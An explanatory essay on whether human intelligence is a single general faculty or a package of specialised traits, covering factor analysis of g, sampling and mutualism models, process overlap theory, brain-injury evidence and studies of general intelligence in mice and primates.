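# Is human intelligence a single general faculty or a package of specialties?

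## What does "general intelligence" mean, and what is in dispute?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all use the term, though not always to mean the same thing, and most of them treat humans as the clearest example.

People usually call human intelligence general because of a comparison with other animals. A beaver builds dams and a honeybee builds comb, each using an inherited skill that is useful for little else. Humans inherit neither skill, yet an engineer who has seen both structures can imagine a huge dam braced inside with honeycomb cells. This flexibility has a drawback, as Darwin noted in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874): a beaver makes its dam about as well on the first attempt as in old age, while a person has to practise before making a stone hatchet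 or a canoe. Humans have also flown rockets to the Moon. Chimpanzees build no dams, hives or rockets, and their brains are roughly a third the size of ours. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024) give that figure in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* and caution that volume alone may be a poor guide to what sets humans apart.

The dispute is about what humans have that chimpanzees lack. On the single-capacity view, one general capacity accounts for most of what human minds can do that other animals' minds cannot. On the package view, human ability comes from a combination of separate traits, chiefly a large brain, tool-making hands, and language with social learning. Arguments between the two views often go wrong at the start because "general intelligence" has at least four meanings.

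### Four senses of the term

Psychologists who study mental tests use "general intelligence" to describe a difference among people. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on puzzles with shapes, and g is the statistical factor that psychologists extract from the positive correlations among such scores.

Comparative psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe a difference among species. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) describes an example from a puzzle-box experiment. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions by watching others, but only human children, aged three to four, copied the three-stage solution.

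General intelligence can also mean the ability to learn new domains, which is the plain meaning of the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this sense in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a falcon would drown in the sea and a sperm whale cannot fly, but humans, whose ancestry fitted them for neither, have designed machines that let them fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than sperm whales. They judge a system's generality by how much it can learn, regardless of what it already knows. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not even play checkers. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, also learned chess, which made it more general, though it still could not fetch milk from a shop.

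In the strictest sense, general intelligence means performance over all possible tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formal measure, universal intelligence, in 2007. Humans do badly by this standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people cannot sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. No finite being could reach every goal in every environment.

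Evidence about one sense of "general intelligence" can be worthless for another. Because g reflects variation among people, a faculty for grammar that was exactly the same in every healthy person would add nothing to it. That faculty could still be the main thing that separates people from chimpanzees. Likewise, whatever makes one person quicker than another may have played no part in the split between the species. For this reason, Cantlon and Piantadosi make claims only about differences between species, not within one.

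Test scores are also a weaker guide to general ability in machines than in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but it does not follow that they match people in all abilities. Even if skill at such puzzles correlates with wider abilities in humans, it need not do so in a system built differently.

The Moon landings are much better evidence of what humans can do collectively than of how well a single unaided brain learns, because a rocket is the work of many generations who could talk and write to one another. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay that its author labels "free speculation", argues that language confounds the comparison with apes. Humans without language could not reach space either, and nobody knows what orangutans would manage if they had it.

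The strictest sense of "general intelligence", which requires a mind to be universal, leads to the opposite mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that unaided humans will never play chess as well as the best programs. But a mind that is far from universal can still learn an enormous range of things.

### Hands first, or mind first?

The dispute is older than psychology. Anaxagoras, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, held that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. His view survives in *On the Parts of Animals*, where Aristotle reports it and argues the reverse, that humans have hands because they are intelligent. Aristotle thought nature gives each organ to the animal that can use it, just as a sensible person would give a flute to someone who already plays rather than hand it to someone else and then teach them. He still thought the hand was important, because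 other animals have one weapon each and can never lay it aside, whereas the human hand "is talon, hoof, and horn, at will", as well as spear and sword.

The flute argument requires nature to plan ahead, which natural selection does not do. Darwin held that humans could not have become dominant without their hands, and that hands could hardly have become good enough to make weapons while they still had to carry the body's weight. In his account, the free use of the arms was "partly the cause and partly the result" of standing upright. He also thought that an animal able to throw a stone accurately or chip a flint had a hand that was nearly good enough, in mechanical skill, to make anything a modern craftsman makes. If he was right, something other than the hand must explain the long gap between the first flint tools and later technology.

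Darwin argued that human minds differ from those of other animals in degree. He saw "no fundamental difference" between the mental faculties of humans and the higher mammals, and thought the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the one between an ape and a human. He also rejected the naturalist Georges Cuvier's rule that instinct and intelligence vary inversely, citing the beaver, which has the most remarkable instincts of any mammal and is also highly intelligent. Darwin did allow for some interference between the two, because the parts of the brain must communicate more freely as intellect grows, and each part may then become less suited to a fixed, inherited response.

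### Modules

In modern versions of the dispute, a domain is a kind of problem, such as finding the way home or learning a grammar. A domain-general process works the same way across many domains, while a domain-specific process serves only one. A module is a domain-specific mechanism in the mind, with its own procedures and often its own built-in assumptions.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby are the best-known advocates of the view that the mind contains many specialized modules. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), they give the example of the desert ant, which wanders far over ground with few landmarks in search of food and then walks home in a straight line. It can do this because its nervous system in effect adds up the distances and directions of the outward trip. They call this sort of competence dedicated intelligence, the ability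 to solve a fixed set of problems, and contrast it with improvisational intelligence, the ability to improvise solutions to new problems. They think humans have both, but that dedicated programs account for a very large share of what the mind does, including acquiring grammar, avoiding bad food, choosing mates and hundreds of other functions.

An adult's specialised skill may have been learned rather than inherited. Judith Burkart and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically and have fixed content, from secondary modules, which an animal builds by learning something until it becomes automatic. Fluent reading is an example of a secondary module. It is fast, effortless and narrow, but reading was invented far too recently for anyone to have inherited the skill. Burkart and colleagues think that human and animal minds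 contain both kinds of module, in proportions that differ widely between species.

### The two views

Cantlon and Piantadosi give the most developed recent version of the single-capacity view. They argue that human uniqueness comes largely from a genetic increase in information-processing capacity, which they define as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. On their view, more capacity lets the same learning machinery pick up rules and patterns that were previously out of reach, so nothing new in kind had to evolve.

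Cantlon and Piantadosi mainly criticize what they call silver-bullet theories, which explain human intelligence by one special adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to reason about other minds. They argue that children have to learn most distinctively human skills, including mathematics and logic, so the specific content of those skills is unlikely to be innate. They add that a silver bullet for language would do little for tool use, and that the rival theories cannot all be right about which adaptation was crucial. They also object to combining the theories into a patchwork, because a theorist who can add a new adaptation for every human skill can explain anything after the fact.

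That last objection is a good one against a list of hundreds of modules, but it has less force against the package view, whose list is short and whose items are visible in the body and in behaviour. The package view is harder to attribute to any one author, because different people defend different parts of it. Darwin named all the ingredients: a brain large in proportion to the body, the hand, social habits, and language, on which human advancement had "mainly depended". But he also credited human inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, so he did not offer the ingredients as a substitute for general mental powers. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), argues that intelligence, sociality and language evolved together as an adaptation to a way of life built on knowledge and cooperation. *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?*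 (2010), a summary of Pinker's account on the blog Why Evolution Is True, also lists dexterity and describes each trait as reinforcing the others.

*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, a paper on why higher intelligence is so rare, comes closest to making the whole claim. It lists a suitable brain, language, tool use and a complex social system that lets knowledge accumulate. These features strengthen one another and may have to evolve together. Even if each is fairly easy to evolve (many animals use tools), the full set might still be very improbable. The paper concedes that nobody can yet test which features are strict prerequisites and which could develop along the way.

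Both views include a large brain, so evidence that brain growth mattered does little to decide between them. The dispute is over the rest of the list. Someone who holds the single-capacity view can accept that language and tools transformed human life, and regard them as things that a sufficiently capable brain will acquire. Aristotle similarly argued that humans have hands because they are intelligent, though he thought nature had planned it that way. A defender of the package view replies that a capable brain with no hands and no one to learn from would achieve very little.

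The two views lead to different predictions. If human intelligence depends mostly on one general capacity, humans should be ahead even on tasks with no obvious connection to speech, tools or social life, such as remembering a sequence or learning a simple association. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that they are ahead on such tasks. Other primates should also have some success in every domain thought to be uniquely human, but fall behind as the amount of information to handle grows, as they did with the puzzle box. If human intelligence depends on a package of specialties, the human lead should be widest where language and social learning can help and much narrower elsewhere, and losing one ingredient of the package should greatly reduce human ability.

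In a sharp version of the package prediction, *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that humans have an innate capacity for complex language, which no other species has, and are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps one and a half times. The author thinks this roughly fits the observations, and would not be surprised if orangutans with language eventually outcompeted humans without it. One commenter asked in response whether a monkey could learn calculus if it could communicate perfectly but was otherwise unchanged. Anyone who expects the monkey to fail must think that the human advantage includes a good deal besides communication. But the commenter doubted that the question makes sense, because communication is itself something that brains do and has no clear boundary.

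The direct test of what language contributes would be to remove it from a human life, which nobody can do. Genie, a girl who spent her first thirteen years in isolation, never developed a first language. But she also suffered severe abuse and had very little stimulation of any kind, so we cannot tell from her difficulties what the lack of language did by itself.

### Breadth without a single faculty

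A mind with many dedicated programs can solve many kinds of problem, and each further program widens the range, so a package of specialties could be very broad without including a general faculty. Cosmides and Tooby say that a century of social science has inferred general-purpose machinery from the flexibility of human behaviour, and they reject that inference.

However, that sort of breadth does not extend to problems that no ancestor faced, such as rocketry, for which there is no inherited program. Cosmides and Tooby accept that dedicated programs cannot improvise individually, and they call the existence of improvisation a profound puzzle. They tentatively propose that it comes from bundling many programs together and adding a "scope syntax", a set of mechanisms that regulate how temporary, local information interacts with everything else in the mind. For example, "the river is low" is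 useful to know today but harmful as a permanent belief about rivers. A mind that keeps track of where and when a fact holds can take advantage of temporary conditions without corrupting its general knowledge.

Other researchers doubt that specialised parts are enough. Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald, in *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* (2005), agree that evolution produced special-purpose learning devices but argue that domain-general ones work alongside them, letting people reach evolved goals through new and accidental associations. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, in *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, adds that g seems at first incompatible with a strongly modular mind, since it correlates with performance in so many contexts. The conflict is milder than it looks, because Cosmides and Tooby make room for improvisation,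 and their theory is mainly about what all people share, whereas g is about how people differ.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that a system has general intelligence to the extent that it can reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings, and they deny that this is a unified capacity. They accept that seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room and solving a word puzzle both take intelligence, but see no good reason to treat the two as expressions of one underlying thing. On this definition, someone who holds the package view can consistently say that humans have general intelligence.

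The two views may also be closer than they sound. A scope syntax that regulates information from every module is itself domain-general, so Cosmides and Tooby's bundle has something general at its centre. Cantlon and Piantadosi, from the other side, argue that better social reasoning or tool use would have helped our ancestors little unless the information could reach the systems for memory, learning and inference. Both accounts require specialised parts and something that connects them. They differ in degree, over how much of the human advantage lies in the connecting machinery.

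## Do human test scores reveal a single faculty?

The best-known argument for a single human faculty of intelligence comes from mental tests. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) found that school marks, scores on simple mental tests and ratings of pupils' common sense all correlated positively. He concluded that every branch of intellectual activity shares "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" (quoted in Geary, 2025, *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*). His wording leaves open whether the shared element is one function or several, which is most of what psychologists have argued about since.

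Hundreds of later studies also found that scores on different mental tests generally correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) calls it perhaps the most replicated result in all of psychology. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, points out that real tables of results often include a few correlations that are low, zero or negative. Nobody seriously disputes the overall pattern, but researchers disagree about its cause.

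### How a factor comes out of a table

Factor analysis replaces many correlated scores with a few new variables. For example, six tests might all correlate with one another at 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Scaling each test's scores to a variance of 1 gives the six a total variance of 6. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the six scores that captures as much of that variance as possible. Because the tests all correlate equally, their weights are equal. The variance this component captures, called its eigenvalue, is then the sum of any row in the correlation table, which is 1 for a test's correlation with itself plus 5 × 0.4 for its correlations with the others. That makes 3, or half the total variance. The other five components capture 0.6 each.

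A principal component includes some of the variance peculiar to each test. Factor analysis in the strict sense excludes that variance and looks for a hidden variable that would explain only the correlations between tests. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.4. A hidden variable that correlates with each test at 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) would produce those correlations, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4. It would account for 40% of the variance in scores, which is close to the 40 to 50% that Kovacs and Conway say g usually accounts for in large and varied sets of tests.

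These figures contain no information beyond the 0.4 that went in. Algebra guarantees a general factor whenever all the correlations in a table are positive. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi generated a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor described 47% of the variance on average, though no common cause had produced any of the numbers. Shalizi also analysed ten attributes of car models and found a leading factor that rose with price, weight, length and horsepower and fell with gas mileage. This factor amounts to the car's size, which is a handy summary of the attributes but not a component of the car that produces them.

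### One factor, or three levels of them

Spearman's original theory went further than the algebra, which made it easier to test. He held that each test measures only g and something specific to that test. If so, test scores should not correlate once g is accounted for. Larger and more varied data sets showed that some still do. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more closely than g can explain, as do mental rotation and navigation. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a set of separate primary abilities, but his theory failed too, because the abilities turned out to correlate with one another.

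Most psychologists now use a compromise, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which arranges abilities on three levels. The bottom level contains narrow skills such as arithmetic and geometry. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving new problems without relying on what one has learned), crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned), visual-spatial ability, speed, and retrieval from memory. The top level is g, which in this model summarises the correlations among the broad abilities.

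A researcher can usually remove g, the top level, let the broad abilities correlate freely, and still describe the scores. Kovacs and Conway think that including g explains those correlations only in the statistical sense. Explaining them psychologically would require saying what g is, and researchers still don't agree on that.

### The same table without a faculty

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear where there is no general faculty. Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small elements, which might be habits, scraps of knowledge or neural processes, and each varies from person to person independently of the rest. Two tests each draw on their own random 400 elements, and a person's score on a test is the sum of its elements. On average, the tests will share 160 elements, or 40% of the 400 in each. The correlation between the scores is the shared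 part of the variance, 160 out of 400, or 0.4.

Six such tests give, on average, the table in the example above and its eigenvalue of 3. Tredoux (2025) shows in *A Gaggle of g's* that if one test draws on a proportion p1 of the elements and another on p2, their expected correlation is the square root of p1 × p2. Tests that use 40% and 90% of the elements would correlate at 0.6. Shalizi ran a variant with 2,766 independent abilities, and factor analysis reduced them to a single factor.

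Tredoux thinks that Thomson's model only restates the general ability it was meant to replace. He argues that any element can help with any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability, and the proportion of elements a test uses is just its correlation with g under another name. The arithmetic partly supports him. In the example, each test correlates at 0.63 with the sum of all 1,000 elements, the same figure that factor analysis gave for the hidden variable. So the sum does behave like g. But somebody could improve one element without affecting the other 999, and people who believe in a single faculty normally mean something more than such a total.

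This sort of model, known as sampling, also faces empirical objections. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although a narrow test should use few elements. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like nearly the same task but correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas it should impair them all if they widely share elements. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), credit these points to the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, and think the objections explain why sampling never won much acceptance. Yet some sampling must occur because, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out, nobody has managed to build a test that measures only one process.

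Test scores cannot settle whether human intelligence is a single faculty. *Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 paper by Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, fits both Thomson's model and Spearman's and finds them statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different pictures of the brain.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, called mutualism, in which the correlations develop during childhood. They compare the mind to a lake. An ecologist who surveyed many lakes might find that clear water, plentiful fish and varied plants tend to go together, and could extract a general factor of lake quality. No single substance has to cause this factor, because in a healthy lake each thing helps the others thrive. Mental abilities may also help one another. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies,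 which in turn make short-term memory more efficient.

In their mathematical version, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off at its own limit, but every other ability raises it slightly. Its final level is its own limit plus a fraction of the combined level of the others. The team simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, using independent limits that averaged 3 and a fraction of 5%. An average ability ends up at 12, of which 3 is its own limit and 9 is 5% of the other fifteen abilities' combined level of 180. Three-quarters of its final level therefore comes from the other abilities.

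The simulated abilities did not correlate without the pushes, but when the pushes were included, they correlated at about 0.5 and one factor fitted the data well. The team also ran a version without pushes in which the limits on the abilities correlated at 0.5, as they would if a single resource such as neural speed set them all. The resulting scores looked much the same, but the two models explain a person's score differently. Under mutualism, one person may have a high g because an exceptional memory improved their other abilities, and another because of an exceptional gift for language.

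Mutualism fits some facts about children that are hard to reconcile with a fixed general capacity. In a 1949 study, test scores from the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at eighteen. Likewise, in the simulation, the starting levels of the abilities have no effect on their final levels.

The theory also predicts that people who are strong in one ability will later gain more in another. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, 2017). People with larger vocabularies improved more at matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of shapes), and people who were better at matrix reasoning improved more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these results far better than a model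 with a single growing g, and better than one in which reasoning improves vocabulary but not the reverse. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* cites a similar result for children aged six to eight.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose two teenagers get the same score in reasoning, but one has a much larger vocabulary. If both abilities depend on some stable common cause, the one with the larger vocabulary probably scored below their usual level on the reasoning test, and will tend to do better next time even if vocabulary contributes nothing. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, say that statistical artefacts may account for the result from Kievit's team, which they had challenged in earlier work. They then examined a newer study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren,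 tested three times, which had also been reported as support for mutualism. They simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. The abilities appeared to raise each other only in the original model. Reversing the order of time should flip the sign of a real effect, but the sign stayed the same. A model without any direct influence between the abilities also fitted very well.

So the simulations show that mutualism could produce the positive manifold, but whether it does is still uncertain. An experiment would be more convincing. If researchers trained one ability and other abilities then grew faster than in an untrained group, no statistical artefact of this kind could explain the difference.

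### Overlapping processes

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea of overlap but specify what overlaps. In process overlap theory, every test requires some domain-specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and many tests also require executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, hold attention and suppress a tempting wrong answer. Their example is the series 2, 4, 8, where the options for the next number are 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people immediately think of 16, but it is not an option, so they have to drop the doubling rule and find another, in which the gaps grow by two and the answer is 14. Anyone who cannot drop the doubling rule will fail the item, however good they are at arithmetic.

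The executive processes act as a bottleneck. Within a domain, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another, but a person has to pass every domain that a question involves, so the model multiplies the chances of passing each one. Suppose Anna has a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and Ben has a 60% chance. If both have a 95% chance of managing the executive part, their chances of solving the whole puzzle are about 86% and 57%. If both have only a 30% chance on the executive part, those figures fall to 27% and 18%, and much of Anna's spatial advantage no longer shows in the scores.

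This explains why g accounts for more of the variance among people with low scores than among people with high ones. Weak executive processes cause failures on tests of every kind, which makes the scores correlate, while the results of people with strong executive processes depend more on particular talents. It also explains why people's worst performance is more closely related to g than their best. In one study, the correlation of g with the slowest reaction times was almost twice its correlation with the fastest, as one would expect if lapses of attention cause the slow responses.

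Kovacs and Conway (2019) report that a new prediction of theirs was also confirmed. They expected the link between low ability and higher correlations to be stronger in tests of working memory, where people must remember things while doing something else, than in tests of simple recall. There is some experimental support too. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that people did worse on difficult matrix puzzles when a second task occupied the executive part of working memory. Occupying only the part that stores words or the part that stores images had no such effect.

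Kovacs and Conway insist that there are several executive processes and that no single one has to take part in every test. Without that claim, their theory would come close to saying that g is executive control. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* presents evidence against the claim. It found that three supposedly different executive functions formed one factor, which it identifies with how fast people take in information. If that holds generally, the bottleneck in Kovacs and Conway's theory is something like a single general capacity. They concede that they have so far defined executive processes only in broad terms, which makes it hard to say how many there are.

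### What brain damage shows

A faculty that people use for every kind of test should have a physical basis, and the best candidate is a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes. Neuroscientists call it the multiple-demand network because it becomes active during many kinds of demanding tasks. Geary describes a frontoparietal network that supports working memory and deliberate problem-solving, and reports that its integrity and efficiency predict differences in fluid reasoning.

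Activity alone does not show that a region is necessary, so researchers also study people with brain injuries. In 2010 Jan Gläscher and colleagues mapped the injuries of 241 patients and found that low g was associated with damage to particular frontal and parietal areas and to the white-matter tracts that connect them. Kovacs and Conway read such studies as evidence for a distributed system in which the prefrontal cortex is especially important. Other work links the prefrontal cortex to attention. Healthy people who score low on fluid reasoning lose track of a task's goal much as patients with prefrontal damage do.

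Brain injuries also count against a single faculty. Damage in one place can ruin spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, while damage elsewhere does the reverse, and similar injuries can separate fluid reasoning from acquired knowledge. These cases rule out a mind that consists only of general ability, but they don't rule out general ability itself. Kovacs and Conway argue that if a person used the same general ability for vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury could not impair only one. But the person might also use a special ability for each task, and lose only one of those.

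The brain evidence has other limits. A large review of imaging studies found no region active in all of them, although frontal and parietal areas appeared most often. Different sets of tests yield practically the same g statistically, but the brain areas that correlate with it depend partly on which tests researchers used. The soundness of white-matter tracts, a promising physical basis for g, explains only about 10% of the variance in g. A network that serves many tasks may still contain many processes, in which case it would fit process overlap theory at least as well as Spearman's.

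### The case for a real g

Defenders of g can reply that an artefact of arithmetic would not be so useful. Kievit and colleagues, who favour mutualism, say that g predicts health, income, mortality and educational attainment remarkably well. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* adds job performance. Tredoux complains that Thomson never dealt with this predictive power.

Researchers who gave the same people several test batteries found that the general factors were identical, provided that each battery covered enough broad abilities. This is further evidence that psychologists did not create g by their choice of tests. If they had, different batteries should have produced different g's. The general factor is also closely tied to a recognisable skill, fluid reasoning, rather than being a vague average of everything. The two correlate almost perfectly. Some studies found them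 to be the same, and most of the others found correlations between 0.93 and 0.99.

Genetic correlations provide a third defence of g. Two traits are genetically correlated when some of the same inherited differences affect both. If genes that raise verbal scores also tend to raise spatial scores, the tests must share something beyond schooling or familiarity with exams. Ciobanu, Stankov and colleagues (2022), in *General intelligence and executive functioning are overlapping but separable*, reviewed studies that search the whole genome for such differences. As their title indicates, the genetics of general intelligence and of executive functioning overlap only partly, so executive processes are probably part of g but not all of it.

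All this is good evidence that g measures something important about people and does not depend on which tests a psychologist chooses, but it does not show that g measures a single thing. Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, an index that summarizes a person's income, education and occupation but does not cause them. Such an index can still be stable and predict a great deal. They suggest that in large, varied test batteries, the special abilities mostly cancel out and the shared executive processes remain, which would give the same g every time.

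Genetic correlations fit the rival models too. Genes that affect one of Thomson's elements would affect every test that uses it. Under mutualism, a gene that improved only memory would eventually improve vocabulary and reasoning, because memory helps them grow. The defenders' case therefore refutes the claim that g is meaningless, but gives little reason to prefer one faculty to a set of processes that overlap or help one another.

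### Differences among people and differences between species

Even if psychologists did find a single cause of g, they could still be ignorant of what separates people from chimpanzees.

Kovacs and Conway argue that g exists only where people differ. They imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who can still reason, remember and make mistakes but has no g. Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, made the same distinction. He wrote that one could discover a mental process by observing one person, but a factor only by observing several.

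A test can require an ability that differences in its scores don't reveal. Kovacs and Conway describe a matrix puzzle in which the right answer depends partly on the colours of some triangles. Among people with normal sight, differences in colour vision would contribute practically nothing to differences in score, since everyone sees the colours well enough, so their scores alone wouldn't show that the puzzle requires colour vision. People who are completely colour-blind would have to guess among three answers even if they worked out the rest of the puzzle.

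A universal faculty for grammar would likewise not show up in the scores. The information capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi credit to humans in general might not either, if nearly all healthy people have about as much of it as they need. So the positive manifold doesn't support the single-capacity view, and the package view would gain no support if Thomson's model or mutualism succeeded. Brain injuries are more relevant because they show how a human mind is put together, not just how people vary, but they don't show which parts a chimpanzee lacks either.

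Average ability and the correlations among tests can move in opposite directions. During the twentieth century, scores on some tests of fluid reasoning rose by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while the average correlation between different tests fell. Even adding 50 points to everyone's score on all six tests in the earlier example would leave every correlation at 0.4 and the eigenvalue at 3. A change that raised all humans equally far above their ancestors would therefore leave g unchanged.

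## Do other animals have general intelligence?

If a general capacity separates people from other animals, those animals should lack it or have much less of it. Some clever-looking behaviour turns out to be rigid. A digging wasp measures the hole where it will leave a larva and some prey, but if interrupted, it has to start the whole routine again. Burkart and colleagues think the earliest vertebrates may have had minds made up entirely of such fixed routines, and they review the evidence that some living animals have something more general.

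Two patterns could be evidence of general intelligence in other animals. One is that individuals of a species that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others, as people do. The other is that some species outrank others on every kind of task, as chimpanzees might outrank lemurs. Neither pattern implies the other, just as we can infer little from g among people about how people differ from chimpanzees.

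### Differences among individuals

The best evidence about individuals comes from mice. The psychologist Louis Matzel and his colleagues test mice on a standard set of five tasks, in which they learn to fear a signal, act in time to avoid something unpleasant, find their way through a maze, tell smells apart and navigate in water. The table lists the main studies of mice and other animals that Burkart and colleagues review.

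| Animals | Tests | Variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mice | Matzel's five tasks | 38% |
| 241 mice | Matzel's five tasks | 38% |
| 40 mice | six tasks, including mazes, a detour and a puzzle | 31% |
| 60 mice | six tasks, plus three measures of activity and stress | 19%, no general factor |
| 30 rhesus macaques | six measures of memory and learning | 48% |
| 22 cotton-top tamarins | 11 tasks, mostly non-social | general factor, no comparable figure |
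| 99 chimpanzees | 13 physical and social tasks | general factor, no figure given |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 tasks from much the same set | two factors, neither of them general |
| 68 border collies | four detours, following a pointing hand, judging quantity | 17% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | six tasks, including colour, shape and spatial memory | 34% |

These percentages depend on the number of tests as well as how strongly the tests correlate. With five unrelated tests, each component would account for 20% of the variance, and a correlation of only 0.22 between every pair would raise the first component's share to 38%. When the macaque researchers analysed only three of their six measures, in 53 animals, the first factor's share rose from 48% to 62%. But if the correlations within each set were all equal, they would be 0.38 for the six measures and only slightly higher, 0.43, for the three.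 Burkart and colleagues liken the mouse figures to the roughly 40% that g accounts for in people, but human test batteries usually contain more tests, so the same percentage implies stronger correlations in people.

Small samples also inflate the figures. When 16 animals take six unrelated tests, the first component typically accounts for about a third of the variance by chance, so the robins' 34% is not by itself evidence of a general factor. The study of 241 mice is much more convincing, since chance would produce only about 25% there.

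Charles Locurto's team found no general factor in 60 mice. Their analysis combined control measures of activity and stress with the cognitive tasks, which would dilute a general factor if there was one. In two later groups, of 47 and 51 mice, they found a factor that accounted for 28 to 34% of the variance, but only after they removed the control measures.

Researchers have also checked what the mouse factor measures. Matzel's group compared it with 21 measures of exploration, strength, balance, senses and stress in 43 mice. Activity, physical ability and fear did not explain it, though mice that explored more learned better. Exploration doesn't seem to be the cause, because calming drugs made mice explore more without improving their learning. The factor was most closely related to selective attention, measured by giving the mice conflicting cues from sight and smell. Training the working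 memory of 29 mice raised their general scores, largely by improving their attention. In 26 mice, the factor also predicted how well they worked out what a new item meant by ruling out the items they already knew. This task is closer to reasoning than anything in the standard battery.

The evidence from primates is thinner, and the two chimpanzee studies disagree. Esther Herrmann and colleagues sorted their tasks into categories in advance, then tested which structure fitted the scores. In the chimpanzees, they found a spatial factor and a second factor that mixed physical and social tasks. In 105 two-year-old children, they found three factors and no general one. If the method missed a general factor in the children, it might well have missed one in the chimpanzees too, and scores on some tasks varied too little to reveal much. But two-year-olds may not have much of a general factor yet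 if, as the mutualism theory holds, abilities start out separate and help one another grow.

Hopkins and colleagues did find a general factor in 99 chimpanzees, and got stable results when they retested 86 of them two years later. The choice of method also affected this result. Researchers often "rotate" factors, redistributing the variance so that each test belongs mainly to one factor. The general factor was present in the chimpanzee scores without rotation but seemed to vanish after it. Burkart and colleagues recommend not rotating factors in studies of g. But both versions describe the same correlations equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which is closer to how a chimpanzee's mind works.

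### Do species keep the same rank?

Deaner and colleagues combined published laboratory results for 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of task, including detours, tool use and tracking a hidden object. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, and the great apes outperformed all the others. Reader and colleagues counted published reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance across these five measures. Bird species that innovate more also tend to use tools more and learn better in tests.

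Counting reports is a risky way to measure intelligence. In a commentary on the review, David Shuker and colleagues point out that observers of a large group watch more animals, so they will see more of every kind of behaviour. That alone would make the counts correlate. Diet could have a similar effect, since leaf-eating primates tend to live in smaller groups, range less widely and have less use for tools. Ludwig Huber adds that an ability may be common even if it is rarely reported. Careful laboratory tests showed that marmosets and their relatives are capable of true imitation, though hardly anyone had reported it.

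Burkart and colleagues reply that noise would not produce such strong correlations with other measures. But the objection is that the data are biased towards large groups, and that bias could also produce strong correlations. A better answer is that the factor from field reports correlates with the factor from Deaner's laboratory tests, where group size has no such effect. The laboratory factor also predicts self-control, measured in a separate project, and the two share about two-thirds of their variance across 11 species.

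The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that a species may fail a laboratory test because of its senses, its movements or its lack of interest in the reward, rather than because it is less intelligent. Burkart and colleagues think that reversal learning largely avoids this problem. An animal first learns which of two options brings food, then the experimenter swaps them and measures how quickly it adjusts. Every animal has to master the first stage before the swap, so poor eyesight or shyness should matter less. Of all Deaner's tasks, reversal learning was the most closely related to the general factor. Locurto objects that a fair comparison would repeat the test with sights, smells and textures for every species, and he doubts that anyone will do so much work.

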